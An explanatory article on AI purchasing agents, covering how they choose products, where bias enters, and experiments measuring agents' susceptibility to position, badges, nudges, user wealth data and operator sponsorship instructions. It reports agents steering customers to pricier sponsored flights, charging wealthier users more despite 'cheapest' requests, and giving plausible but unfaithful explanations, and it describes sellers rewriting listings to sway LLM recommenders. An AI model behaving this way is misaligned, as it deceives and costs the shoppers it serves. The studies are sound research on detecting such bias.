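# Explanations from AI purchasing agents, and whether shoppers can detect bias in what they recommend

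## How a purchasing agent arrives at a recommendation

A purchasing agent is an AI system that finds, compares and recommends products for a person, and may also place the order. Most run on a large language model, a program that learns to generate text from vast amounts of it, together with tools for searching shops and, more recently, for paying them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and that many of them research products there. According to Digiday's *Amazon’s shopping agent now takes orders by text*, Amazon says more than 400 million customers used its agent, Alexa for Shopping, in the year to November 2026.

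AI purchasing agents give reasons for their recommendations, and shoppers often have no other way to see how the agent chose. The company that runs the agent, called the operator, gives it standing instructions that the shopper does not see, and some operators sell advertising. The agent's reasons may therefore be untrustworthy, and a shopper may not notice a biased choice. Bias here means a systematic influence on the recommendation that does not serve the shopper's stated interest.

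In an invented example, a shopper wants well-rated earbuds at a good price, and the catalogue lists eight pairs. Pair A costs $50 and has a rating of 4.6 out of 5. Pair B costs $80, has a rating of 4.5, and is sponsored, meaning someone has paid to promote it, whether or not the shopper knows. The agent recommends B "for its excellent reviews". The reason is not false, since 4.5 is a good rating, but it supports A more strongly because A is rated higher.

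### One purchase, from request to checkout

The shopper sees only the request they typed, but the agent usually works from more than that. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a product-research mode that, at launch, drew on past conversations and stored memories of the user. Amazon's agent keeps a running record of preferences, so one mention of marathon training shapes later suggestions. The input also includes the operator's standing instructions. Bias can enter before any product has come up. For example, an agent that has stored an old conversation about expensive headphones may take "a good price" to mean a higher price than the shopper intended.

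The agent then asks follow-up questions, typically about budget, who will use the item and which features matter. The shopper sees these questions but cannot know which others the agent could have asked instead. Amazon now sells advertisers a place at this stage. AdExchanger's *Amazon Gets Conversational With New Agentic Ad Formats And Brand Controls* describes a demonstration in which a search for "coffee maker" brings up a prompt reading "Help me decide", labelled as sponsored. Clicking it opens a conversation in the brand's colours, with choices such as "maximum automation" and "works with capsules", and the exchange often narrows quickly to the sponsored product. In the earbuds example, suppose that B has noise cancelling and A does not. If the agent asks "Would you like noise cancelling?", it gives B an advantage that the shopper will remember as their own preference.

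The agent then retrieves candidate products. ChatGPT takes product data from web pages, from feeds that merchants supply and, according to OpenAI's *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT*, from the catalogue of Shopify, a company that hosts online shops. Commercial rivalry leaves gaps in this data. Digiday's *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers* reports that Amazon blocks the programs OpenAI uses to read websites, so ChatGPT finds Amazon's products and prices through third-party deal-tracking sites and then links to Amazon's search results. The shopper sees what the agent retrieved, sometimes with sources, but not what is missing, and the agent can't recommend a product that never reaches the candidate list.

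The agent or a separate system then ranks the candidates. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, once a shopper has picked a product, ChatGPT ranks the merchants who sell it by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant makes the item. ChatGPT's first answer typically shows the first merchant's price, which may not be the lowest available. Shoppers see the order but not the weights behind it. In December 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said that dots, the company's always-on assistant, might look at "price, availability and reviews against your budget", but did not disclose how much each counts, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*. A small bonus for sponsored products at this stage would be enough to put B above A.

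At the selection stage, a language model may make the actual choice. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs. In one, the language model reads the request and the candidates as text and generates the recommendation. In the other, it supplies inputs, such as a numerical summary of each product description, to a conventional recommender, which makes the choice. When the language model chooses, anything in the listing's text can influence it, including features that have little to do with the product's quality. A cue is any feature of a listing or its presentation, such as position, a badge or a slogan, whose effect on the choice can be tested. In experiments, position and platform endorsements have both swayed shopping agents. The shopper sees the winner, perhaps a few runners-up and, with some agents, a trace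 of the model's reasoning.

Wording the advice is a separate stage. ChatGPT may simplify titles and descriptions, summarise reviews from public websites and attach labels to product images. OpenAI cautions that it does not verify the reviews, and that its "Budget-friendly" label might mean that reviewers often mention good value, not that the product has the lowest price. On Amazon, Conversational Briefs lets advertisers tell the system how they would like it to present their goods, although they cannot choose which reviews it brings up. Biased wording can influence shoppers without changing which product the agent chooses, since a warm enough description of B gives them little reason to go back and look at A.

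Checkout is the last stage. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) describes how this works with ChatGPT Wallet, the payment tool that OpenAI released in November 2026. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check. This protects well against unauthorised payments but does little against a biased recommendation, because someone who approves $80 for B is confirming the product and the price, and the comparison with A happened several stages earlier. Some systems require less approval. Amazon's customers can switch on automatic buying at a target price, and Walmart has announced spending limits, with $50, $100 and $200 as its examples, within which an agent could buy without approval each time. Shoppers may be slow to accept this. *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI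 płacić za zakupy*, a Polish news report, cites a survey by the identity-software company Okta in which only 31 per cent would let an agent complete a purchase unchecked.

### Four sources of bias

The same recommendation of B could have four quite different histories.

The model may have learned the preference in training. If its training text praised B's brand for years, the model may lean towards B before it reads any listings. Such a preference can affect the recommendation, because OpenAI says that ChatGPT, when picking products, considers responses the model generated before looking at new search results. The preference can exist without anyone having paid for it, and quite possibly nobody knows about it.

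An agent may favor a product because its operator asked it to. An instruction such as "prefer partner brands where they suit the request" (an invented example) would be enough, as would a rule in the ranking system. The operator may be a different company from the one that made the model. Anthropic's *Claude for commerce* offers businesses sample code for building shopping agents on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and each business owns what it builds. The same model could then recommend product A in one shop and product B in another solely because the shops gave it different instructions, which customers of neither shop can read.

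B's seller may have tailored the listing. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that promote an item by subtly changing its description, and note that recommenders built on language models are especially vulnerable to these attacks, as well as to older tricks that use fake accounts and fabricated reviews. Much of this tailoring is ordinary marketing rather than an attack. Businesses sell services that make products more visible to AI systems, under names like "generative engine optimisation". The operator gains nothing from a seller's manipulation and may be harmed by it as much as the shopper is.

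An agent may also recommend B because it is weak. It may stop reading after the first few results, miss a discount, or mistake an old price for the current one. When OpenAI launched its shopping research mode, which ran on a version of its smaller model GPT-5 mini, it warned that the mode might make mistakes about price and availability. An occasional mistake is not bias, but a shopper whose agent gets worse deals every month is losing money systematically. No seller or advertiser arranged this loss, so there is no sponsor to disclose or slogan to delete. It can be detected only by giving a better agent the same task.

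Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, instead distinguish paid advertising, platforms that favour their own products, and outsiders who manipulate the system. They match these with disclosure, antitrust enforcement and platform security respectively, which helps in deciding who should act. But paid advertising and self-favouring both reach the shopper through the operator. The classification also starts from somebody's commercial interest, so it has no obvious place for a preference picked up in training or for mistakes by a weak agent.

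### What the companies say about paid placement

ChatGPT has carried advertisements since February 2026, when OpenAI began testing them in the United States. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says they appear only on the Free and Go plans, are labeled and separate from the answer, and do not influence it. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* described product results as "selected independently" and free of influence from any OpenAI partnership. The later version keeps only the statement that they are not ads. AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* reported the change in November 2026 and gave as "the cynical take" that OpenAI is leaving room for marketing partnerships. That may be right, but the deletion does not show that anyone is paying for recommendations now. OpenAI has also begun testing Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining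 advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that a user can talk to after clicking an ad. OpenAI has not ruled out ads in dots.

Amazon puts advertising inside the conversation. In *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026), Amazon Ads tells advertisers that their existing campaigns are automatically eligible to appear in Alexa for Shopping. A sponsored product can also be one of the handful of options the agent sends back through its text-message service, but purchases the agent completes on its own stay free of ads. Google allows ads above, below and in some markets within AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, according to Qiu and Mei's May 2026 summary of its documentation. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reported a count of such ads across five shopping categories that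 November. Perplexity, an AI search company, stated as of May that an algorithm ranks its product listings and that advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products. Anthropic made the broadest promise in *Claude is a space to think*, pledging to keep Claude ad-free, with no sponsored links beside conversations. Axios covered the pledge on 4 February in *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026), and Qiu and Mei add that it also excludes advertisers' influence on responses and unsolicited product placement.

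Apart from the legal duties of disclosure, these are companies' descriptions of their own conduct, and they deal mainly with payments. An operator could keep all these promises and its agent could still recommend B because of a seller's cleverly written listing or the model's bias toward a brand.

### Biased compared with what?

Calling the recommendation of B biased means comparing it with some other choice, so the judgment depends on the benchmark used. The natural benchmark is the shopper's stated criteria, here a good rating and a good price. But in most requests, shoppers don't specify how to weigh one criterion against another. If B had a rating of 4.9 (again invented), an agent could fairly recommend it to someone who cared a great deal about ratings, and we could not show from the request alone that the agent was wrong. Hard limits do not help much either. OpenAI evaluated its shopping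 research mode by the percentage of recommended products that met the user's requirements. If the shopper had asked for earbuds under $100 with a rating above 4, A and B would both qualify, and an agent that always chose the sponsored pair would get a perfect score.

We don't need an exchange rate between criteria when one product dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on every stated criterion and better on at least one. A is cheaper than B and has a higher rating, so B can't come out ahead however price is weighed against rating. The agent's choice of B is therefore wrong on the stated criteria, whatever the other six pairs are like. Real catalogues seldom contain dominant options, so researchers often have to construct these cases.

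The remaining benchmark is the choice that the same agent makes without the cue. This calls for a counterfactual test: change one factor, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the choice changes. Qiu and Mei give the idea a formula. Let x be the promoted product, u the user's preferences, c the context and π the commercial intervention. The influence of the intervention is then

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c),

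the probability that the agent selects x when the intervention is present, less the probability when it is absent. The "do" indicates that the experimenter sets the condition rather than waiting for it to occur. If the agent picked B in 70 of 100 runs with the sponsorship and in 20 of 100 without it (invented numbers), the influence would be 0.7 − 0.2, or 50 percentage points.

This measure doesn't require an opinion about which earbuds are better, which makes it useful but also limits it. The agent may be biased even without the sponsorship. If a model learned in training to favor B's brand, it will choose B in both conditions, and the measured difference will be zero even though the shopper overpays by $30. A sponsorship might also tip the choice between two equally good pairs, which influences the agent without leaving the buyer worse off. An evaluation therefore needs to compare the agent's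 choice both with what it chooses when the cue is removed and with what the shopper asked for. The second comparison is harder when an agent acts without a request, since there may be no stated criteria.

### Explanations, faithful and plausible

An explanation is an account of why a choice came out as it did, such as "B, because of its excellent reviews." A stated reason is an explanation that the agent itself gives, either in its message to the shopper or in its visible reasoning.

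A post-hoc explanation comes after the choice, from a different process than the one that made it. Suppose a conventional ranking system picks product B and then passes the product page to a language model, which writes "great sound for the money". The language model took no part in the decision. Its explanation might match the actual reason for the choice, but nothing ensures that it does.

A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the choice. If the agent switches from B to A when the sponsorship is removed, then "I chose B because it is a sponsored product" is faithful. A plausible explanation is one people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. "For its excellent reviews" is plausible because reviews are a sensible basis for buying earbuds and B's are good. Most shoppers would find "B was third in the list" absurd, but it could be faithful.

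Wang and colleagues list language models' ability to write readable justifications as an opportunity for trustworthy recommendation. Readability mostly helps make a justification plausible. The shopper with the earbuds can confirm in a few seconds that B's reviews are good without learning whether they affected the recommendation.

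## Measuring what sways the agent's choice

To judge whether "for its excellent reviews" is a faithful explanation, we need to know why the agent chose B. A single purchase doesn't reveal this, because B had good reviews, a sponsor and possibly the top slot, and any one of these might have been enough.

Researchers identify what influences the agent's choice by repeating the counterfactual test many times, running the same purchase on pages they alter at random. They do not need access to the model's inner workings and do not rely on the explanations it generates.

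### How a randomised listing experiment works

To control what the agent reads, the experimenter builds a shop or intercepts web pages on their way to the agent. On each run they shuffle the products' positions, and in a random half of the runs they add one cue, such as a "Best seller" badge, to one listing. They keep the shopper's request the same, and may also give competing products identical prices and ratings so that neither price nor rating can decide the choice. After enough runs, they compare how often the agent picked the product with the cue and without it. The method works equally well for measuring the effect of an operator's instruction to favour sponsors.

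Shuffling is necessary because cues appear together in real shops, where a sponsored product usually carries a label and sits near the top of the page. In an invented example, an agent picks B from the bottom row in 10 per cent of runs without the label and 8 per cent with it. In the top row, the rates are 30 per cent without the label and 26 per cent with it. The label slightly lowers B's chances in both rows. But comparing an ordinary listing at the bottom with a sponsored one at the top would show a rise from 10 to 26 per cent, which could be mistaken for an effect of the label when it comes entirely from the row.

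The next question is how many runs are enough. Take the earlier invented example, in which sponsorship raised B's selection rate from 20 to 70 per cent, with 100 runs in each condition. The standard error of that difference, which measures how far luck alone tends to move it, is

√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) ≈ 0.061,

or about 6 points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 38 to 62 points. A hundred runs per arm (that is, per condition) are plenty for an effect this large. But if the true rates were 55 and 45 per cent, the interval would stretch about 14 points either side of the estimate, and the experimenter could easily miss the effect.

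A common rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed in each arm:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the selection rate and d the smallest difference worth detecting. From a base of 50 per cent, detecting a shift of 10 points takes 16 × 0.5 × 0.5/0.1² = 400 runs per arm, or 800 in total. Detecting 5 points takes 1,600 per arm. The 16 reflects two conventions, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real effect. Together they require the difference to be about 2.8 standard errors, and 2 × 2.8² is close to 16.

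These calculations treat each run as an independent observation, which can overstate the evidence. If an agent gives nearly the same answer every time it sees the same page, we can learn little from 400 runs on that page about other pages, and even less about other earbuds. A good experiment therefore also varies the products and accounts for the similarity between runs on the same products.

### Position and badges

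In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES that shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and a request to pick a good product for a typical person. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers generated 500 pages with random positions and badges and small random changes to price, rating and number of reviews. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

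All three models favoured the top row but differed on columns. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. With identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick a given one about 4.5 per cent of the time in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often in the second or third column of the top row. Strong position effects remained even when the agents received a plain ranked list of product data instead of a picture of the page. Telling the agents to ignore position did not help much.

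To separate the influences, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for analysing choices. It gives each product a score U made up of contributions from its position, badges, price, rating and reviews, and sets the probability of choosing product j to

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ).

Adding β to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the estimated β for a "Sponsored" tag is −0.135. A product that the agent would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time has odds of 1 to 9. The tag multiplies these odds by e^−0.135, or 0.87, which lowers the probability to 8.9 per cent. For an "Overall Pick" badge, the shop's own endorsement, β is 1.060, which raises the probability from 10 to 24.3 per cent. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "Sponsored" tag lowers the probability from 10 to about 8 per cent, while the "Overall Pick"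 badge raises it to 19.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 42.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The tag's penalty does not show that these agents resist advertising, because it applies when position is fixed, and advertisers often buy a better position. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving up a row helps a product far more than the tag hurts it.

Agents sometimes choose the worse product even without a cue. In separate tests, Allouah and colleagues offered products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, the same gap as between earbuds A and B. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better-rated product in 28.7 per cent of runs and the older GPT-4o in 71.7 per cent, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never failed. So when an agent recommends B over A, the cause could plausibly be a weak model rather than the sponsorship, and only a comparison with and without the sponsorship can show which.

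A listing's wording can also affect the agent's choice. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the purchasing agent, without inventing features, and ran 200 trials before and after. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the combinations of category and model showed no detectable change, but one mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1.

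### Nudges, and what happens when nothing else differs

ABxLab is a tool that alters web pages before an agent reads them. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) used it on a simulated shop to test 17 models in over 80,000 trials. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one of the products in the cart. The researchers added a sentence under one product's title, or under neither. They used ten such nudges, including a claim to be a best seller, a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter and an offer of free shipping.

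The researchers ran the experiment on three sets of product pairs. In the unmatched pairs, the products could differ by up to 10 points in rating (on a 100-point scale) and by up to 50 per cent in price. The second set had equal ratings, and the third had equal ratings and prices. Thirty people recruited online made 50 choices each, but only on the unmatched pairs. The figures below are the average change, in percentage points, in a product's chance of being chosen when it carried a nudge.

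| Chooser | Unmatched | Ratings matched | Ratings and prices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-5's 53 points and the 9.9 for people are not directly comparable because the conditions differ. On the same unmatched pairs that people saw, GPT-5 moved 13.4 points, only slightly more than they did. Cherep and colleagues state that the agents exceeded human susceptibility on every dimension they measured, but their own table shows that nudges moved nine of the 17 models less than people on unmatched pairs. The large gap is in the response to ratings. A higher rating raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by 61.8 points, against 5 for people, and the human figure was not statistically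 distinguishable from zero. A shopper who asked for well-rated earbuds might want an agent to respond strongly to ratings.

GPT-5's results across the three sets suggest that it roughly prioritizes ratings, then price, then the nudge. When ratings were equal, a lower price shifted its choices by 75.5 points. The nudge has its full effect only when rating and price are both equal. Cherep and colleagues describe this pattern as a hierarchy of decision rules. If it holds for the earbuds, a "Best seller" line on B would shift GPT-5's choices by much less than 53 points, because A has a better rating and a lower price. The matched figure applies best to a choice between nearly equal products, where the shopper also has less to lose.

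Some of the smallest models responded little to nudges because they hardly compared the products. GPT-4.1 Nano was about 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it was shown first. If the order had never varied, the weak response to nudges might have looked like resistance to marketing.

Stating the user's preference explicitly greatly changed how the agents responded to nudges. When Cherep and colleagues told a subset of six models that the user distrusts expert recommendations, the nudges had almost no effect. The agents followed the nudge nearly every time when told that the user values such recommendations highly. The study measured these effects only by what the agents put in the cart, though the agents also wrote out their thinking before each action.

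### Newer models in larger shops

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their exact numbers should not be applied to newer ones. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in nine simulated marketplaces where the agent must search, compare and check out by itself. Each request has exactly one best product, which meets every hard requirement and is best on every stated preference. Each marketplace has a neutral control version and a version with eight common sales practices switched on, including sponsored placement, biased ranking and "drip pricing", which reveals compulsory costs late. These practices favour randomly chosen products other than the best one, while the catalogue and true prices stay the same.

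This design measures harm to the shopper as well as influence on the agent, because any product other than the best one is a worse purchase by the shopper's own criteria. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product in 78.6 per cent of neutral runs and in 17.3 per cent of runs with the sales practices on. The strongest agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before acting), fell from 91.0 to 53.8 per cent.

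Turning on all eight practices at once is a severe test, so the results for single practices are more informative. In the general-retail marketplace, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort chose correctly in every neutral run. Sponsored placement alone lowered the share of correct choices to 63.3 per cent, biased ranking alone to 75.0 and drip pricing alone to 83.3. Each of the other five practices lowered it by between 1.7 and 10 percentage points. All eight together lowered it to 51.7 per cent, so placement accounted for most of the drop.

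More reasoning helped considerably. In the same marketplace, with all eight practices on, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 51.7 per cent at low effort to 90.0 at high effort. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, similarly found in 7,000 sessions with five language models that position affected the final choice mainly at lower effort. Both the agents and human shoppers in field data were less likely to inspect listings further down, though the drop was smaller for agents, which searched more widely. Unlike the shoppers, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle.

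Wadi and Ma suggest that once agents do the searching, a product's displayed attributes may matter more than its placement. That may hold for lists the agent reads in full, but *CAVEAT* also includes a harder test with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort found the best product in 90 per cent of neutral runs. With the sales practices on, it failed in all 50 runs. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable but inferior product. High effort had made the agent better at comparing products, but it still did not look at enough of them.

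A follow-up supports this diagnosis. Li and colleagues had the agent turn the shopper's request into a fixed written specification before browsing, and gave it a tool to check before buying whether it had searched enough. Its success rate on the harder test rose from zero to 80 per cent. With similar advice in its instructions instead, the agent succeeded only 13.3 per cent of the time.

The order of words in the shopper's request also affected the agent's choice. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for products with two equally important qualities, such as low weight and long battery life in a laptop, and swapped the order in which the request named them. Of the products it inspected, the agent chose the one that was best on the first-named quality in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. A request for "well-rated earbuds at a good price" may therefore get a different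 answer from "earbuds at a good price, well rated", and the shopper would have no reason to suspect it.

### Putting a price on a cue

Selection rates have a ceiling. If two badges each make the agent choose a product every time, the rates cannot show which badge is stronger. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoid this by raising the price of the product that carries the cue until the agent chooses it only half the time. That premium is the cue's price-equivalent. In symbols, if S(g) is the share of runs in which the agent picks the cued product when it costs a fraction g more than its rival,

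price-equivalent = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ ½.

The two products must be matched in everything else, and each must appear first equally often.

Take two listings for equivalent earbuds at $50, one of which adds that it is a best seller. Suppose the agent picks that one in every run at equal prices, in 62 per cent of runs when it costs 12 per cent more, and in 38 per cent when it costs 18 per cent more (invented numbers). The share passes one half between those two premiums. Drawing a straight line between them puts the crossing at

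12 + 6 × (62 − 50)/(62 − 38) = 15 per cent,

so the best-seller line is worth $7.50. An agent shopping for a customer who cares nothing for popularity would pay up to about that much extra because of one sentence.

Buecheler and colleagues ran this procedure on six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, with eight premiums from zero to 26 per cent. They tested mostly older models, with GPT-4o as the reference. The line "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" won all 144 headphone trials at equal price. Its price-equivalent was 12.9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 17.1), or about $17 on a $130 product. A neutral sentence also won nearly every trial at equal price but was worth only 2 per cent. "Only a few left in stock" won 95 per cent of trials and was worth 1.6 per cent. Selection rates alone would have made these three cues look similarly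 strong.

The same calculation works with the ACES estimates. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.060 to a product's score, and price subtracts 1.623 times its natural logarithm. The two cancel when the price rises by a factor of e^(1.060/1.623) = 1.92, a premium of 92 per cent. This is much larger than the premium for any cue in the headphone trials with GPT-4o. Part of the reason may be that ACES pages show eight products that differ in many ways besides price, whereas the two headphones were nearly identical except for price. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) converts the advantage of a better position in a list of hotels into dollars per night.

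A high price-equivalent can also mean that the model barely reacts to price. When two identical products had no cue and one was priced 10 per cent higher, GPT-4o chose the more expensive one in about 1 per cent of trials, and Amazon's Nova Micro chose it in 44 per cent. With the strong best-seller line, Nova Micro still chose the cued product at more than double the price, but this doesn't measure how persuasive the line is, because the model often chose the more expensive product without any cue. Buecheler and colleagues therefore run a test without cues alongside every audit, and advise against ranking models by price-equivalent alone.

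The dollar figures are rough even for one model. Across the six pairs of headphones, the value of the strong best-seller line ranged from 10 per cent to more than 26. Rewording the request changed the estimated values of the stronger cues by up to about 8 points. GPT-4o would probably pay noticeably more for the best-seller line than for the scarcity line, but the $17 figure is not a reliable estimate for other products.

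### When the shopper's own data changes the choice

The experiments so far varied the shop and kept the shopper the same. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) instead varied the shopper, to test whether an agent treats people differently when they ask for the same thing. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, a preprint from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, they gave 13 models access to the profiles and email inboxes of 32 invented people who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every agent recommended five flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes from the same 200 options at the same fixed prices.

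When the request was neutral, such as one mentioning a meeting in Chicago, eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain with usable results. The price gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5. Agents with access to personal data recommended flights that cost an average of $85 more for wealthy users, and $51 less for poorer ones, than those recommended by an agent that knew nothing about the user.

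Whether this is bias depends on what the shopper wants. A wealthy shopper may well prefer a comfortable seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues accept that their neutral requests cannot settle the matter, so they also had the users ask for the cheapest option. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. The shopper had given an explicit criterion, and the agent departed from it because of information the shopper had not offered as a reason to spend more. The gap was far smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($20). The $208 is the difference between the two groups, although the preprint at one point describes it as the excess over the cheapest flight.

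Hiding the financial part of the profile reduced the flight gaps to less than $20. Hiding other parts usually did not, and GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew by 40 per cent when the researchers blocked employment data. The agents could also infer wealth from emails without seeing a financial profile. Including a maximum price in the request reduced the gap more than using the word "cheapest" and brought it close to zero for most capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

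The people and inboxes were synthetic, and each person was simply rich or poor, which probably gave the agents a clearer signal than a real inbox would. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different design. It infers how much language models would pay for features of a trip, and finds that information about the user can sharply raise or lower the amounts. This influence makes explanations hard to judge, because information about the user doesn't appear in any listing. "Business class suits your trip" could be the agent's real reason, or it could hide the fact that the agent chose business class because the user can afford it. A test that varied only the flights wouldn't reveal which.

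### What can mislead

Almost all of these experiments took place in simulated shops. ACES has no product pages, and its agent chooses from one screenshot. This isolates the decision but leaves out searching, which is where GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in the large catalogue. *CAVEAT* includes the search, but each of its requests has a single correct answer, which real requests often lack. None of these figures measures how often a commercial assistant gives its customers bad advice. That would require an audit of the consumer product itself, in which outsiders usually cannot rearrange the shop.

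A forced choice between two items exaggerates some effects, because the agent cannot decline both or ask a question, and must pick one even when the products are identical. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3 per cent of all trials, and in about 65 per cent when the cue gave it little basis for choosing. A selection rate of 50 per cent can also hide an effect. An agent that always picks the first product will pick each of two products half the time if their order alternates, and so appear indifferent between them.

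The results also go out of date. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales in the mock shop shifted between products although the catalogue had not changed. Two models available at the same time can differ just as much. On identical hotel-booking tasks in *PriceBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini at $393. An experiment's results therefore apply to the model version and instructions tested, and a company that changes either needs to run it again.

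The hardest problem in interpreting these results is that many cues are evidence of quality. If 10,000 people really bought a pair of headphones, that is useful information for a buyer, and an agent that gives it weight is not obviously biased. GPT-4o showed some ability to distinguish relevant cues from irrelevant ones. On a coffee machine, a recommendation by experts in the relevant field was worth about 22 per cent, while one by "audio experts" was worth about 2 per cent. Random assignment removes any link between badge and quality inside the experiment, but the agent cannot know that, and in a real shop the badge might be informative.

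One way to separate evidence from presentation is to give the agent the same information in different forms. Buecheler and colleagues described one product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and its rival with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Both statements express the same fact, yet GPT-4o would pay 22.3 per cent more for headphones with the first wording, while Llama 3.3 70B would pay nothing extra. No shopper's criteria could justify paying for the difference, so this result is much better evidence of bias than the best-seller result.

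However, an explanation's faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the cue deserved its influence. If adding an "Overall Pick" badge moves the agent's choice from A to B, a faithful explanation has to mention the badge, even if trusting it was sensible.

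## Checking what the agent says when a sponsor pays

An operator can also bias the agent through the agent's standing instructions, and a test that changes only the listings will not expose this. If the earbuds shop tells its agent to favour partner brands and B's maker is a partner, the agent may recommend B instead of A. It may praise B without mentioning the $80 price, or call A "a basic option" even though A has the higher rating. It may also leave out that B's maker pays the shop.

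Each of these needs its own check. An agent that states every price correctly, for example, may still never mention the sponsor.

### The flight-booking experiments

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies such conflicts between user and company by the conversational norm each one breaks. The norms come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a cooperative speaker is truthful, relevant and clear, and says as much as the listener needs but no more. An agent breaks the norm on quantity, for example, if it brings up a sponsored product after the customer has chosen another, or if it leaves out a price. The paper also draws on American rules against deceptive advertising, which hidden sponsorship may violate. Its remaining categories are recommending a more expensive sponsored product over a similar cheaper one, describing it too favourably, sending the user to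 a paid service for something the agent can do itself, and promoting a product likely to harm the user.

Wu and colleagues tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In the main set-up, the model is the assistant on a flight-booking website. Its instructions are to favour three randomly chosen sponsoring airlines, in wording such as "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". A customer needs to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model is shown two economy flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $699. They call the sponsored flight almost twice as expensive, but with these price ranges it is usually more than twice as expensive.

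Each customer had a short description. Richer customers had jobs such as neurosurgeon or law-firm attorney, and poorer ones worked in fast food or a warehouse, or were single parents. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, customer type and reasoning setting (answering directly or working through the problem first).

Most models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight in more than half of trials. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials overall. When the customer was poorer, only eight of the 23 models still did so more than half the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus averaged 27 per cent. With extended reasoning, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the sponsored flight to anyone. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference.

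*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models. On average, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0 per cent. Individual models ranged from 17 per cent for Phi-4-mini to 81 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, so the result does not depend on one company's training.

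### Richer and poorer customers

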